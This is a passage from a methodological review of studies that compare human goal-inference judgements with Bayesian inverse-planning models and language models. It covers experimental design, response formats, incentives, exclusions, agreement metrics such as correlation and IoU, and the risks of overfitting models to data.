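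In one animation, the agent walks up and then turns right. When each key worked only once, people thought the agent wanted gem B, because for any other gem it would have gone to the nearer keys on the left. When keys were reusable, one key on the right could open both doors on the way to gem A, and people rated A and B about equally likely. LIRAS's ratings shifted in the same way, but the language models working alone still chose only B.

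LIRAS matches the participants' judgements about as well as one half of the participants matches the other. Each half has only about ten people, so this benchmark is probably too low, as it was in Block Words, and a model can exceed it without capturing human judgement better than people do. The small groups may also partly explain why the correlations here are lower than in the two earlier studies with a helper robot, where 30 to 50 people judged each puzzle.

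LIRAS's results are more mixed than Ying and colleagues claim in their abstract, where they write that it outperformed the best existing models in every domain. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored higher than LIRAS on two of the five versions, though the differences are small and the confidence intervals overlap. LIRAS is clearly ahead in the version with reusable keys and in two older tasks. In the food-truck task, LIRAS correlated at 0.75 with people's judgements of what the student wanted, and o3 at 0.45. In the other, where people watched an astronaut cross different kinds of ground, LIRAS was much better than o3 at judging how much the astronaut valued the packages along the way (0.87 against 0.33), but slightly worse at judging which ground was hard to cross (0.75 against 0.80).

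It isn't clear how much of o3's difficulty came from reading the pictures. LIRAS uses a program to cut each picture into squares for Gemini to examine separately, and the other models had no such help. To test whether seeing was the problem, the researchers gave Gemini the finished description of the puzzle and asked it to answer without the inverse planner. Its correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.57, so reasoning was a serious problem too for this small model. The researchers didn't run this test on o3, which might have done better with a correct description.

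GPT-4V scored 0.10 on a similar two-player game in 2024, so o3's 0.81 in 2025 suggests rapid progress, although the puzzles and procedures differed. The o3 result also weakens the case that a machine needs an explicit inverse planner to give answers like people's in these puzzles.

### Agreement with an ideal observer

In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) use the language model for more of the reasoning. In their system, LAIP, the language model generates hypotheses about what an agent likes and estimates how probable each action would be under each hypothesis. A separate calculation then applies Bayes' rule. LAIP has no planner, so the language model determines what counts as sensible behaviour.

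The researchers tested LAIP on a simpler task related to the food-truck task. An agent walks between rooms to reach one of three restaurants and can't see from its starting point whether the Japanese one is open. It goes far enough to see that the restaurant is closed, turns back and eats Chinese food. The agent probably likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second. Out of 20 hypotheses, LAIP with GPT-4o gave this one a probability of 48%. GPT-4o on its own gave it 1%, or 12% when the researchers asked it to go through the steps of the calculation in a single answer.

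LAIP's main correlation of 0.94, reported in July 2025, is with an ideal Bayesian observer. Gelpí and colleagues had no human judgements for this task. They argue that LAIP must be close to human intuition because a similar Bayesian model matched people well in an earlier study by Baker and others. This makes a match with people plausible, but LAIP and people could each correlate strongly with the ideal observer and less strongly with each other, because they might differ from it in different ways. If people's answers correlated at 0.90 with the ideal observer's, their correlation with LAIP's could be as low as 0.70.

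Gelpí and colleagues also ran LAIP on the goal questions in MMToM-QA, a set of questions about people looking for objects in an apartment. With GPT-4, LAIP answered 67.5% correctly, compared with 74.0% for humans and 34.0% for GPT-4 alone. LAIP and humans can have similar overall accuracy and still disagree on many questions, and their accuracy differed widely on some kinds of question. When the person in the story had a false belief about where the object was, humans answered 77% correctly and LAIP only 47%. When the person had updated a belief, LAIP answered 80% correctly and humans 65%.

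### A model trained to explain behaviour

*MindZero* removes the separate inference step as well. During training, which doesn't require labels for the true goals, a language model looks at a sequence of actions, proposes goals and gives each a probability. A planner then calculates how likely the actions would be under each goal, and the language model gets a higher reward for giving more probability to goals that make the actions likely. An additional reward for considering several goals discourages it from settling on one too early.

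The gridworld test uses a 10×10 grid with eight coloured objects. A simulated person wants to put two of them side by side, and each question offers two answers, such as which object the person will pick up next. These are the percentages of correct answers on 300 questions in June 2026:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| MindZero, trained from Qwen3-VL-4B | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.7% |
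| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B without the training | 37.7% |

These scores involve no human judgements. The simulated person follows short routes with occasional random steps, so a high score means that a model can predict this kind of planner. The small specialised model was trained on 2,400 questions from the same game, while the general models had no training on the game. Its top score is therefore unsurprising, and Gemini 3 Pro's 83.7% may be more impressive. GPT-5.2 scored no better than guessing, even when allowed to reason at length. These general models date from before June 2026, and newer ones may do much better.

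In the study, combining a language model with explicit inference did not always improve its score. AutoToM, an earlier system that has a language model build an agent model and then applies Bayes' rule, raised GPT-5.2's score in the gridworld to 57.3% but lowered Gemini 3 Flash's to 47.0%. AutoToM can't read images, so it worked from written descriptions. Ying and colleagues also tried AutoToM in 2025, but gave up on the comparison because the language models they used to describe the animations left out or invented important details.

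A second gridworld test required the model to help while the simulated person was still working. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which ran without extended reasoning so that they could keep up, saved no time. Their guesses about the goal changed so often that the helper kept turning around and never picked anything up. The trained model made the person 23% faster. Answering a single question correctly is evidently easier than inferring someone's goal consistently from one step to the next.

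*MindZero* includes an experiment that measured how much the system helped people. Twelve students at Johns Hopkins University did household tasks in a simulated apartment while a helper guessed their goals. Compared with working alone, they were 19.7% faster with the trained model, 23.4% faster with Gemini 3 Flash and 2.6% faster with the untrained model. The difference between the trained model and Gemini 3 Flash was not statistically significant. The researchers didn't ask anyone to watch the tasks and guess the goals, so these results can't show whether the model's guesses resemble a human observer's.

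## Which design choices make human responses informative?

A human response can favour one model over another only if the models predict different responses. In Baker and colleagues' mazes, a rule based on the agent's last move agreed with the best model on most displays, so only a small group of trials showed which was closer to people's reasoning.

Suppose a researcher thinks two models are equally likely to be right and asks one person whether the agent's goal is A. Assume the person says yes with the probability that the correct model gives to A. If both models give A a probability of 0.9, each answer is as likely under one model as under the other, so the response doesn't help the researcher tell which model is right. If one model gives A 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, a yes raises the first model's chance of being right from 50% to 90%. Either answer reduces the researcher's uncertainty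 from one bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, to 0.47 bits, so the response provides 0.53 bits of information.

### Choosing scenes by expected information

The same calculation works for any number of models and possible responses. It gives the expected information gain (EIG) of a design:

EIG(design) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | data, design)]

Here θ is whatever the researcher wants to find out, such as which model is right. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty equal to −Σ p log₂ p over the possible values of θ. E is the average over all the data the experiment might produce, weighted by each outcome's probability under the models, so researchers can compare designs before they recruit anyone.

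Real disagreements between models are often much smaller than 0.9 against 0.1. In the maze trials with a detour, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the last-move rule gave the two about equal probability. If each person had simply picked A or B in those proportions, one response would have provided only about 0.02 bits, and it would take more than 25 of them to match the single response in the example above.

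*Optimally designing games for behavioural research* (Rafferty, Zaharia and Griffiths, 2014) applies this idea to computer games that double as psychology experiments. An earlier conference paper, *Optimally Designing Games for Cognitive Science Research*, explains the basic approach, which is to model a player's actions mathematically and infer the settings of a cognitive model from them. This is much like inverse planning, with the participant as the agent. The researchers simulate players and search for the version of the game with the highest expected information gain. In tests with games about learning concepts, the best versions needed only half as many players for the same precision, according to the abstract of Rafferty's talk *Optimal game design for behavioral research and educational assessment*.

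*Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, University of Edinburgh, July 2026) extended the method to planning tasks. The study used Mouselab, a task in which a branching tree hides a reward of −4, −2, 2 or 4 at each node. Players can reveal as many rewards as they like before choosing a path through the tree, but each reveal takes 1 off their score. The researchers simulated players who planned one, two or three steps ahead and remembered only the last two or five rewards they had seen. They then tried to infer each player's limits from its clicks.

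On a two-level tree, the clicks carried no information, because all six types of player behaved alike. On a five-level tree, the method identified both limits correctly in 88% of cases, compared with 17% for guessing. The five-level tree gave the most information about five of the six types. But for four of them, a three-level tree gave the most information per click, which matters if participants have limited time. All the players were simulated. In this test, choosing the largest tree worked as well as the calculation.

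Dubey and colleagues select planning tasks that reveal a planner's limits, rather than scenes in which observers judge someone else's goal. The formula would also work for goal inference if θ stood for rival models of the observer.

Alanqary and colleagues designed their animations by hand, trying to make one explanation of each mistake more natural than the others. For example, turning back for forgotten keys one step outside the house might look like a slip, while walking all the way to the bus stop first looks more like bad planning. But the planning mistakes in the word task were short enough to look like slips. Calculating the expected information in advance might have shown that these animations would barely distinguish between the models.

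The calculation is limited to the models that the researcher has thought of. A scene on which those models all agree can show that they are all wrong, if people respond differently. A good set of scenes therefore includes some of these. It also includes ordinary scenes, because a set made up entirely of hard cases makes simple rules look worse than they would in everyday use.

### Where to stop the animation

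How informative a response is depends on when in the animation it is collected. Suppose two models of the observer differ only in how reliable they assume the agent to be, with β at 1 or 0.25, and the agent is in the corridor with gem A at one end and gem B at the other. Before the agent moves, both models give B a probability of 0.5. After two steps towards B, they give it 0.98 and 0.73, and a yes-or-no response carries 0.11 bits about which model is correct. After ten steps, both are above 0.99 and a response carries 0.003 bits. Responses collected near the end of a journey are therefore mostly ones that every reasonable model predicts.

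Alanqary and colleagues paused the word animations after every two actions, because picking up a block and putting it down takes two. In the gem task, they chose the judgement points by hand. Regular pauses prevent researchers from choosing moments that suit their model, but produce many easy judgements. Choosing the pauses by hand lets researchers focus on moments when the models disagree, but the overall score then depends on their choices.

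Pausing also gives people time and help they wouldn't have in everyday life. In the 2024 version of Block Words by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, participants could replay the latest part of the animation, or all of it so far, before they typed a guess. Replays should have reduced forgetting, which the researchers suggested as one reason people differed from the model. If many participants used the replay buttons, forgetting is a less convincing explanation.

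### What each response format loses

Alanqary and colleagues let people select several goals if these seemed equally likely, and split the probability equally among the selected goals. With three gems, this allows only seven answers: any one gem, any of the three pairs, or all three.

A participant who thinks red is 70% likely and yellow 30% likely cannot report those probabilities. If they follow the instructions and select only red, the researchers record 100% for red. If they select both, the researchers record 50% for each. Averaging over participants can recover the 70–30 split, for example, if 40% of them select only red and 60% select both. But that average depends on how willing people are to select a second gem as well as on how likely they think it is. If everyone held the 70–30 belief and followed the instructions, the average would be 100% for red, and a model with the same beliefs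 would appear to be off by 30 percentage points.

Typed guesses have the same problem, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also split the probability equally among them. Participants couldn't reserve any probability for words they hadn't thought of yet, so someone with one weak hunch looks as certain as someone who is sure. Typing does show which words come to mind without a list to suggest them. But when a word is missing, researchers can't tell whether the person never thought of it, rejected it or didn't bother to type it.

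In their blocks puzzle, Chandra and colleagues asked participants whether someone had touched each block. This question doesn't give away the possible words either, but the answers may reveal little about which word a participant had in mind. The printed scenes use the letters D, E, G, G, I and R, which spell both "digger" and "rigged". If all the blocks start on the table, a person building "digger" from the bottom up puts E on R and then adds the two Gs, while a person building "rigged" puts E on D and adds the same two Gs. Both have touched the same three blocks, so a participant could be wrong about the word and still answer correctly for every block.

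Separate ratings also don't show how a participant's beliefs about different blocks are related. A participant who thinks each of two blocks has a 50% chance of having been touched may believe that the person touched exactly one of them, or that the person touched either both or neither.

Alanqary and colleagues asked participants to explain what they had seen, which people don't do in any of these formats. They asked after each of the last two animations a participant watched. Everyone correctly said so when there was no mistake, and 81% of participants in the gem task and 70% in the word task noticed when there was one. But they correctly identified mistaken actions only 20% of the time, and some couldn't remember the details of a mistake they had noticed.

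The researchers conclude, plausibly, that people don't need to recognise a mistake consciously to infer the goal. But while the best-fitting model distinguishes slips from bad plans, people may simply allow for some unspecified mistake. Goal judgements alone can't show which they do, so it would be useful to ask more people what went wrong.

### Graded answers and disagreement between people

Many AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, have only one official answer per question. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, checked whether people agree with those answers. They took 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, moral judgement and theory of mind, and collected 2,685 responses from 117 people. Participants rated the possible answers on sliders from 0 to 100, then rated their confidence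 in each judgement on a second slider.

People agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time on average:

| What the questions asked about | Agreement with the official answer |
|---|---|
| Simple ethical choices | 88% |
| People's beliefs and actions (BigToM) | 82% |
| Irony, dark humour and reasoning about fantasy worlds | 73% each |
| Whether an action is morally permissible | 72% |
| Everyday social situations | 68% |
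| Ambiguous social stories | 53% |
| Whether a remark is supportive | 45% |

One benchmark labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but people rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average. A system that learned the benchmark's labels perfectly would disagree with most people about this remark, so a high score on such a benchmark is poor evidence that a system is human-like.

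Ying and colleagues chose these benchmarks because the subjects are partly matters of opinion, so the 69.7% is weak evidence about benchmarks in general. They collected about ten responses per question on average, and only about four for the ambiguous stories, which is too few to describe how opinions are distributed. They divided the slider for supportive remarks into three roughly equal parts, for unsupportive, neutral and supportive, so random answers would match the label about 33% of the time. The 45% for supportive remarks is therefore above chance, though they call it worse than chance because they put chance at 50%.

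People often gave confident answers in the middle of the scale because they thought a remark was moderately supportive, not because they were unsure. A single slider without a confidence rating would miss this difference. Confidence ratings would also help in goal inference, where one person might give the blue gem 50% after working out that blue and yellow fit the agent's path equally well, while another might give it 50% without having worked out anything. In the 2021 experiments, "I don't know" looked the same as a considered judgement that all the goals were equally likely.

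Averages can also hide disagreement between people. Ying and colleagues use the example of "The Dress", a photograph in which some people see a blue and black dress and others a white and gold one. The average answer makes people look very uncertain, although nearly everyone is sure of what they see. Similarly, if half the participants in a gem puzzle were certain that the goal was the blue gem and the other half were certain that it was the yellow one, a model that gave each gem 50% would match the average perfectly but would not match any participant's judgement.

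Ying and colleagues make five recommendations for tests of human-like AI:

1. Compare machines with real people, using samples large enough for the results to be replicable.
2. Compare the whole spread of people's answers with the spread of the model's, instead of reducing them to a majority vote.
3. Record graded judgements and uncertainty from each person.
4. Base the tasks on an explicit theory of the ability being tested.
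5. Use rich, realistic tasks, and keep the ambiguous questions on which people disagree.

The puzzle-world experiments partly follow the first recommendation because they collect human judgements, though some samples are small. They also deliberately include ambiguous scenes. They follow the second and third recommendations less closely, because they mostly compare models with people's average answers and often use response formats that don't let people express degrees of belief.

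### Comprehension checks and payment

The three main studies of these puzzles used different checks, payments and rules for leaving out data:

| Study | Check on understanding | Payment | What the researchers left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alanqary and colleagues | Tutorial and four or five questions | $1 for every 10 points, with points for the probability given to the true goal | 2 of 20 people in the gem task and 5 of 32 in the word task |
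| Chandra and colleagues | Questions that people had to answer correctly to continue | A fixed $1.25 or $2.00 | Some squares of the grid, but no participants' data |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Tutorial and quiz | $15 an hour plus a bonus for correct guesses | 175 of 800 responses |

Comprehension checks make the comparison fairer. The models have the rules built in, so a participant who doesn't realise that each key works only once is solving a different puzzle, and their wrong answers aren't evidence of how people infer goals. But people who pass a quiz may still not use the response format as intended. In the 2024 study, the researchers judged that many participants who had completed the quiz hadn't followed the instructions for updating their guesses.

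Training can also shape people's expectations about the agent. If the agent in Chandra and colleagues' sample video took an efficient route, participants may have learned to expect efficiency, which the model also assumes. Close agreement between their judgements and the model's would then partly reflect the training.

Paying for accuracy gives people a reason to concentrate, but it may also lead them to work out the correct answer instead of giving their first intuition, for example by replaying the animation, counting moves or checking several possibilities. This matters for claims that people use only a few samples, which are most interesting as explanations of quick judgements. Chandra and colleagues paid everyone in a given task the same amount regardless of performance, which gave participants less reason to work out the answer carefully but also less reason to try.

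The payment rules in the other two studies have a further problem, because they reward people for hiding their doubts. In the 2024 study, a correct word earned 10 cents divided by the number of guesses. Someone who thinks "take" is 70% likely and "make" 30% likely can expect 7 cents from typing "take" alone, but only 5 cents from typing both. The expected bonus is 10 cents times the average probability of the listed words, so adding a less likely word always lowers it. A participant who cared only about the expected bonus would type just the word they thought most likely. The points in the 2021 experiments work the same way.

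Other rules reward honest probabilities. With two possible goals, for example, researchers could let people enter any percentage and pay them 1 − (1 − p)², where p is the probability they gave to the true goal. Someone who believes the odds are 70 to 30 can expect to earn 0.79 by reporting those odds, 0.75 by reporting 50 to 50 and 0.70 by reporting 100 to 0. Such rules are harder to explain, though, and participants who don't understand them may not respond to the incentive.

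Feedback may also have changed people's answers during the 2024 study by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. After each of their eight scenarios, participants saw how many bonus points they had earned. Because some scenarios were designed to make an obvious word look right at first, participants could have learned to distrust obvious words, whereas the models started afresh each time. Comparing people's answers in their first and last scenarios would show whether this happened.

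### Who and what the researchers leave out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues excluded 36 responses in which people never changed their guesses and 139 in which they added guesses but never removed any. This removed 22% of the 800 responses and left an average of about 39 people per scenario. Many of the excluded participants may have misunderstood the task, but others may have had no reason to change a guess that was right at the first pause, or to remove guesses they still found plausible.

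These exclusions also affect two of the study's findings. The first is that the model best explained how many guesses people kept. Leaving out people who never discarded a word probably made the human lists shorter and more like the model's. The second is that people held on to misleading guesses for longer than most versions of the model did. The people who never changed their guesses held on longest, so including them would probably have made that difference larger. Analysing the data with and without the 175 responses would show how much each finding depends on them.

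Alanqary and colleagues excluded people who failed two or more comprehension questions or who scored too few points. The minimum score was 10 in the gem task (average 28) and 20 in the word task (average 37). Points measure how much probability a person gave to the true goal, so the score rule excludes people for being wrong, although the researchers took low scores as a sign of careless guessing and the minimums seem lenient. Suppose 18 of 20 people give the true goal a probability of 80% and the other two give it 33%. Excluding those two raises the average from 75% to 80%, which would bring it closer to any model that is good at finding the true goal.

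A safer exclusion rule doesn't depend on whether people's answers are correct. Shah and colleagues, for example, excluded people who answered repeated puzzles inconsistently. This can still make people's judgements look more consistent than they are, but it doesn't directly favour people who agree with the model.

Researchers can also leave out scenes instead of people. In an appendix, Chandra and colleagues state that they excluded no data from their analyses, yet they describe some squares of the keys puzzle as excluded from analysis. The agent couldn't have reached some of these squares without a key, so leaving them out does no harm. It could reach others but had no reason to visit them, for example because they were far from the doors and it was already holding the pink key. The researchers explain that asking about these squares repeatedly confused participants about how the task worked.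 Both statements about exclusion can be true if the researchers dropped the squares after a trial run and then kept every answer from the main experiment.

It was reasonable to avoid this confusion, which could have affected people's answers about other squares. But avoiding it removed a test that the model might have failed. When an agent with the pink key is far from the doors, the model has to attribute the agent's position to a series of random slips on the way to one of the gems. A person might wonder instead whether the agent is lost or isn't looking for a gem at all.

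Ying and colleagues note that people's answers can vary because the evidence is ambiguous or because they interpret the task differently. They recommend keeping ambiguous evidence and stating which kind of variation a test is meant to measure. For the omitted squares, researchers could ask a separate group of people about each square only once and let them answer "none of these gems". If people often chose that answer, the problem would lie in the model's assumption that the agent must want one of the three gems, rather than in participants' understanding of the task.

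## What does an agreement score measure?

Suppose people split their probability equally between goals 1 and 2, and a model splits its probability equally between goals 1 and 3. The two distributions overlap on half of their probability. Researchers use three main measures to score a comparison like this, and the measures can give very different impressions of how closely the model matches people.

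Most studies report Pearson's correlation, r. If h is the probability people give to a goal and m is the probability the model gives to it, then

r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √(Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²)

where h̄ and m̄ are the averages of h and m. The sums usually cover every goal at every judgement point. The other two measures compare the probabilities directly:

IoU = Σ min(h, m) / Σ max(h, m)

Total variation distance = ½ × Σ |h − m|

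A closer match means a higher IoU and a smaller distance.

| People's answer | Model's answer | Possible goals | r | IoU | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% each for goals 1 and 2 | 50% each for goals 1 and 3 | 3 | −0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| The same | The same | 5 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| The same | The same | 100 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 34%, 33%, 33% | 3 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

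The disagreement about goals 2 and 3 is the same in the first three rows, but the correlation rises as the list of goals gets longer. This is because every extra goal that gets zero from both people and the model counts as agreement. IoU and total variation distance don't change, because such a goal adds nothing to their sums. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose IoU for the open-ended version of Block Words because the blocks could spell hundreds of words, and most of them got zero from nearly everyone.

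In the last row, people are almost sure of the first goal and the model gives all the goals nearly equal probabilities, yet the correlation is perfect. Scaling the model's answers into a narrower range or raising them all by the same amount doesn't change the correlation. Separate ratings can all be too high because, unlike probabilities for a full list of goals, they don't have to add up to 1. If people think there is a 20%, 40% and 60% chance that someone touched each of three blocks, and the model gives 40%, 60% and 80%, r is 1.

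Correlation is a poor test of how confident a model should be. In the corridor with a gem at each end, models with β at 1 and at 0.25 differ greatly in confidence after two steps towards gem B. Yet their answers for both gems, taken before the first step and after each of the two steps, correlate at 0.98. This may partly explain why Ying and colleagues found in 2023 that many noise levels matched people almost equally well. Scatter plots like those of Chandra and colleagues help because they show whether the points lie near the diagonal or along some other line.

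IoU and total variation distance always give the same ranking of two answers by closeness to people's, because IoU equals (1 − distance) / (1 + distance). But their averages over several judgement points can rank two models differently. A model that matches people's answers exactly at one point and has no overlap with them at another has an average IoU of 0.50 and an average distance of 0.50. A model with a distance of 0.45 at both points has a better average distance but a worse average IoU, at 0.38.

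### Easy judgements can hide hard ones

Suppose that at four hard judgement points, people put the probability that the agent wants the blue gem at 40%, 60%, 40% and 60%, and the model puts it at 40%, 40%, 60% and 60%. The correlation is 0. If we add two easy points where the agent clearly wants blue and two where it clearly doesn't, and both people and the model answer 100% at the first two and 0% at the others, the correlation over all eight points is 0.96, although the model is no better at the hard ones.

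Easy judgement points raise both a correlation and an average IoU. The average counts every point equally, while a correlation gives the most weight to values furthest from the mean, which are usually the easy ones. Reporting separate scores for early and late judgement points, or for clear and ambiguous scenes, would show where the agreement comes from.

### How well do people agree with each other?

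A model's correlation of 0.80 with human judgements is impressive if two groups of people also correlate at 0.80, but disappointing if they correlate at 0.99. Researchers usually estimate the correlation between groups by randomly splitting the participants in half, correlating the two halves' average answers, and averaging the results over many such splits.

At least three of the studies described so far include a human benchmark. The 2024 Block Words study and the 2025 study of LIRAS, the system that writes its own puzzle rules, compared one half of the participants with the other half. The 2024 study of the assistant CLIPS compared individuals with the group average, which is an easier benchmark for a model to beat. A single person's answers contain slips and guesses that mostly cancel out in an average, so a reasonably good model can easily be closer to the average than a typical participant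 is.

Split halves also set the bar too low, but researchers can estimate by how much. If people differ only by independent random noise, a standard formula estimates the highest correlation that a perfect model could expect with the full group's average:

highest expected r = √(2 × r_halves / (1 + r_halves))

In the LIRAS study, judgements from two halves of the participants correlated at 0.73 to 0.80. If these figures are uncorrected, a perfect model should correlate with the full group at about 0.92 to 0.94. LIRAS scored 0.74 to 0.79, so it appears to reach the human limit only when compared with the split-half figures. IoU has no equally simple correction, but researchers could score the model against the same half-sized groups that they use for the human benchmark.

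Noisy human answers can also make a machine look better than it is. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines this effect in language models that label text. In one test, five people had judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is complete. Over all the sentence pairs, people scored 0.70 with each other, and the majority label of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3 scored 0.72 with the human majority, so the model seemed as good as a person.

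The results changed when Elangovan and colleagues separated the pairs by how much people had agreed. On the pairs that divided people most, the model scored 0.37 and people scored 0.04. On the pairs where all five people had given the same label, the model scored only 0.83, while people scored 1.00. Selecting pairs with unanimous labels guaranteed that human score, so a sixth person would probably have fallen short of it too. The overall comparison also favoured the model, because its score compared one majority with another, while the human score compared individuals. Still, the model sometimes contradicted a unanimous group, which the overall score did not show.

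The same problem arises in goal inference experiments, because they deliberately include ambiguous scenes. A model could match the human benchmark overall by doing well on scenes where people disagree, while still making mistakes that no person would make on the clear ones.

### Choosing the settings that fit best

Most of these models have settings that the theory doesn't specify, such as β or the size of the planning budget. Alanqary and colleagues in 2021, Ying and colleagues in 2023 and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues in 2024 all chose the settings that agreed best with the human judgements, then reported agreement with those same judgements. Some of that agreement may therefore be luck, because the settings could fit quirks of those participants and scenes.

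When researchers try more settings, luck has more influence on which one scores best. For Block Words, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list ranges that allow 700 combinations of prior, noise and planner settings, and up to 600 more for the guessing program and the number of samples. With the best guessing program, the IoU for two samples was only 0.011 above the average for all five sample sizes. If the five were equally good and chance moved each score independently by about 0.01, the best would typically be about 0.012 above the average, so chance variation that small would be enough to explain why two samples came first.

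Testing the model on held-out data, which was not used to choose the settings, removes most of this advantage. Researchers can choose the settings using half the participants and score the model on the other half. This guards against quirks of the participants but not of the scenes, because both halves saw the same ones. Holding out scenes is a harder test, and closer to what a theory of goal inference should do, which is to predict judgements about behaviour not used to adjust it. Lopez-Brau and colleagues went further in their study of cookie crumbs by fixing the settings before collecting any data.

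Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested how sensitive their results were to the settings. In Block Words, open-ended SIPS matched people better than guessing alone did under almost all the settings they tried, so that ranking doesn't depend on a lucky choice. The score itself is more sensitive, because when the researchers used ordinary word frequencies without flattening them, the model matched people poorly, even with more samples.

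Comparisons between models are fair only if all the models get the same information and amount of tuning. The comparison with exact inference in Block Words was fair in this sense, but the comparison with GPT-4V in the CLIPS study wasn't, because GPT-4V was given only one frame of each animation. It also helps to know how a model with no understanding would score. In a puzzle with three gems, a program that always assigns each gem a probability of one third has an IoU of 0.20 when people are certain of one gem and 1.00 when they are completely undecided.

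### Could the model have failed?

Even a high score on fresh data may be weak evidence. Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), argue that psychologists give theories too much credit for fitting data. A reader also needs to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, and whether the theory would have fitted every plausible result just as well.

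In the corridor, for example, a modeller can choose β to match any average from 50% to 100% for gem B after two steps towards it. Nobody expects people to go below 50%, so a perfect match to this one judgement is no evidence for the model. Two judgements together do test it. If people give B 73% after the second step, β has to be 0.25, and the model then has to give B 62% after the first. A human average of 90% after the first step would count against the model. But if there were so few participants that the average could be off by 30 points, even 90% would be inconclusive.

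Roberts and Pashler knew of no theory supported mainly by good fits that had led to demonstrable progress. Rodgers and Rowe offered six counterexamples, including Kepler's work. The *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)* accepted the three from outside psychology as good science, but for a reason other than good fit. It was clear what those theories ruled out, so the data could plausibly have contradicted them. Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, likewise asks whether a theory has survived a test it might well have failed.

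Some goal inference models could have failed, because similar models did. In Baker and colleagues' third maze experiment, the model with a subgoal matched people's judgements closely, while the model with one fixed goal didn't match them at all. That result is much more informative than the first experiment's, where even the last-move rule did well. But a modeller who is free to switch between variants after seeing the data can match people's judgements in many tests, even if each variant alone would have failed some of them.

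Researchers could check whether a model's flexibility accounts for its agreement score by fitting the model to invented answers, such as those of an imaginary participant who always picks the nearest gem. If the model fits these nearly as well as it fits real people's answers, its flexibility explains much of its score.

### Choosing the tasks and the models

In 2013, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis made a broader complaint about Bayesian models of thinking. They suspected that researchers were choosing tasks on which people happen to look Bayesian, and adjusting the models to suit each task. For example, people are good at judging whether a tower of blocks will fall but often wrong about which way a balance beam will tip. The same physics applies to both, so a theory tested only on towers would look better than it should.

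Goodman, Frank and colleagues (2015), in *Relevant and Robust*, defended the models. Marcus and Davis had criticised one of their examples, a theory of how people understand each other's words, for using an arbitrary rule to turn probabilities into choices. Goodman, Frank and colleagues replied that work on this theory had used the same rule throughout. In a 2014 blog post, *Response to Marcus & Davis (2013)*, Michael Frank had written that the model had no numerical settings fitted to the data, that he and his colleagues had already used the rule in a 2009 paper, and that repetitions of the experiment gave very similar results. He thought the only part of the criticism left was a request to try the model on more tasks.

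*Still searching for principles*, the reply by Marcus and Davis, conceded the point about consistency, but only for that theory. They wrote that, elsewhere, some models assume people choose the most probable answer, others that people choose answers in proportion to their probability, and others that people report the median. Two models of very similar tasks with a bouncing ball used different rules, one with four settings tuned to the data. In a study of infants and squeaky toys, the model included four hypotheses, but Marcus and Davis counted 43 that seemed about equally plausible and more than 7,500 models a theorist could have built from them.

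This last objection is weaker for most of the puzzles described here, because participants know that the agent wants one of three gems or is spelling one of five words. The researchers therefore don't have to guess which hypotheses participants are considering. Marcus and Davis also objected to loose claims that people reason optimally, but that objection hardly applies to models designed to explain why people miss words like "chump".

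The complaint about adjustable models applies to inverse planning. It has mostly kept the softmax rule for actions, much as the theory of communication kept its rule for choices. But its planner changed between 2020 and 2024, its list of possible mistakes differs from study to study, and modelling Block Words required flattening the word frequencies and choosing among four guessing programs. Each change was reasonable, but together they give modellers a lot of freedom.

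Task selection is also a concern, since researchers often designed the scenes around behaviour their model could handle. But they have followed Frank's suggestion and applied the approach to mazes, crumbs, gems, words and falling blocks. Success in all of these makes it unlikely that the approach works only by accident. The evidence would be more convincing if a single model, with one set of settings fixed in advance, predicted people's judgements in all of them.

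### When the average describes nobody

Besides hiding disagreement between people, an average can change gradually when no individual's belief does. Suppose each observer in the corridor says 50–50 until something convinces them, then jumps to complete certainty that the agent wants gem B. If about 24% have jumped after the first step and 46% after the second, the group's average goes from 50% to 62% to 73%. The Bayesian model with β at 0.25 predicts these same values, so it matches the average perfectly, although no observer updated gradually or ever held a belief of 62% or 73%.

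Scoring each person separately would reveal the difference. After the second step, the model's IoU is 1.00 with the group's average, but 0.58 with an observer who is certain and 0.62 with one who is undecided. Single answers are noisy, which lowers individual scores even if the model is correct, so researchers would need to compare the model's scores with those of a rival, such as a model in which people make up their minds all at once.

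In their 2025 paper on benchmarks, Ying and colleagues advise researchers to decide whether a model should describe one person or a population. For a population, they recommend using about as many model runs as people. They also point out that one person's errors tend to resemble each other more than they resemble other people's. In the corridor, someone who was certain after the first step should normally still be certain after the second, and a model of individuals should reproduce that pattern within a single run.

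In Block Words, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also averaged the model's results, running the two-sample model 100 times on each scenario before comparing the average with people's judgements. The model's IoU of about 0.35 therefore measures how closely the average of 100 runs resembles the average judgement of about 39 people, not how closely one run resembles one person's judgement.

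## What would agreement from few samples show about how people think?

A model can match people's answers closely and still reach them in a very different way. In 1982, the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation. The computational level covers what problem a system solves and what the right answer would be, the algorithmic level covers the steps the system takes to get there, and the third covers the physical machinery, such as neurons or chips. The claim that people judge goals roughly in line with Bayes' rule is computational. It could be true even if the algorithmic claim, that people imagine about ten journeys per goal and weigh them up, is false.

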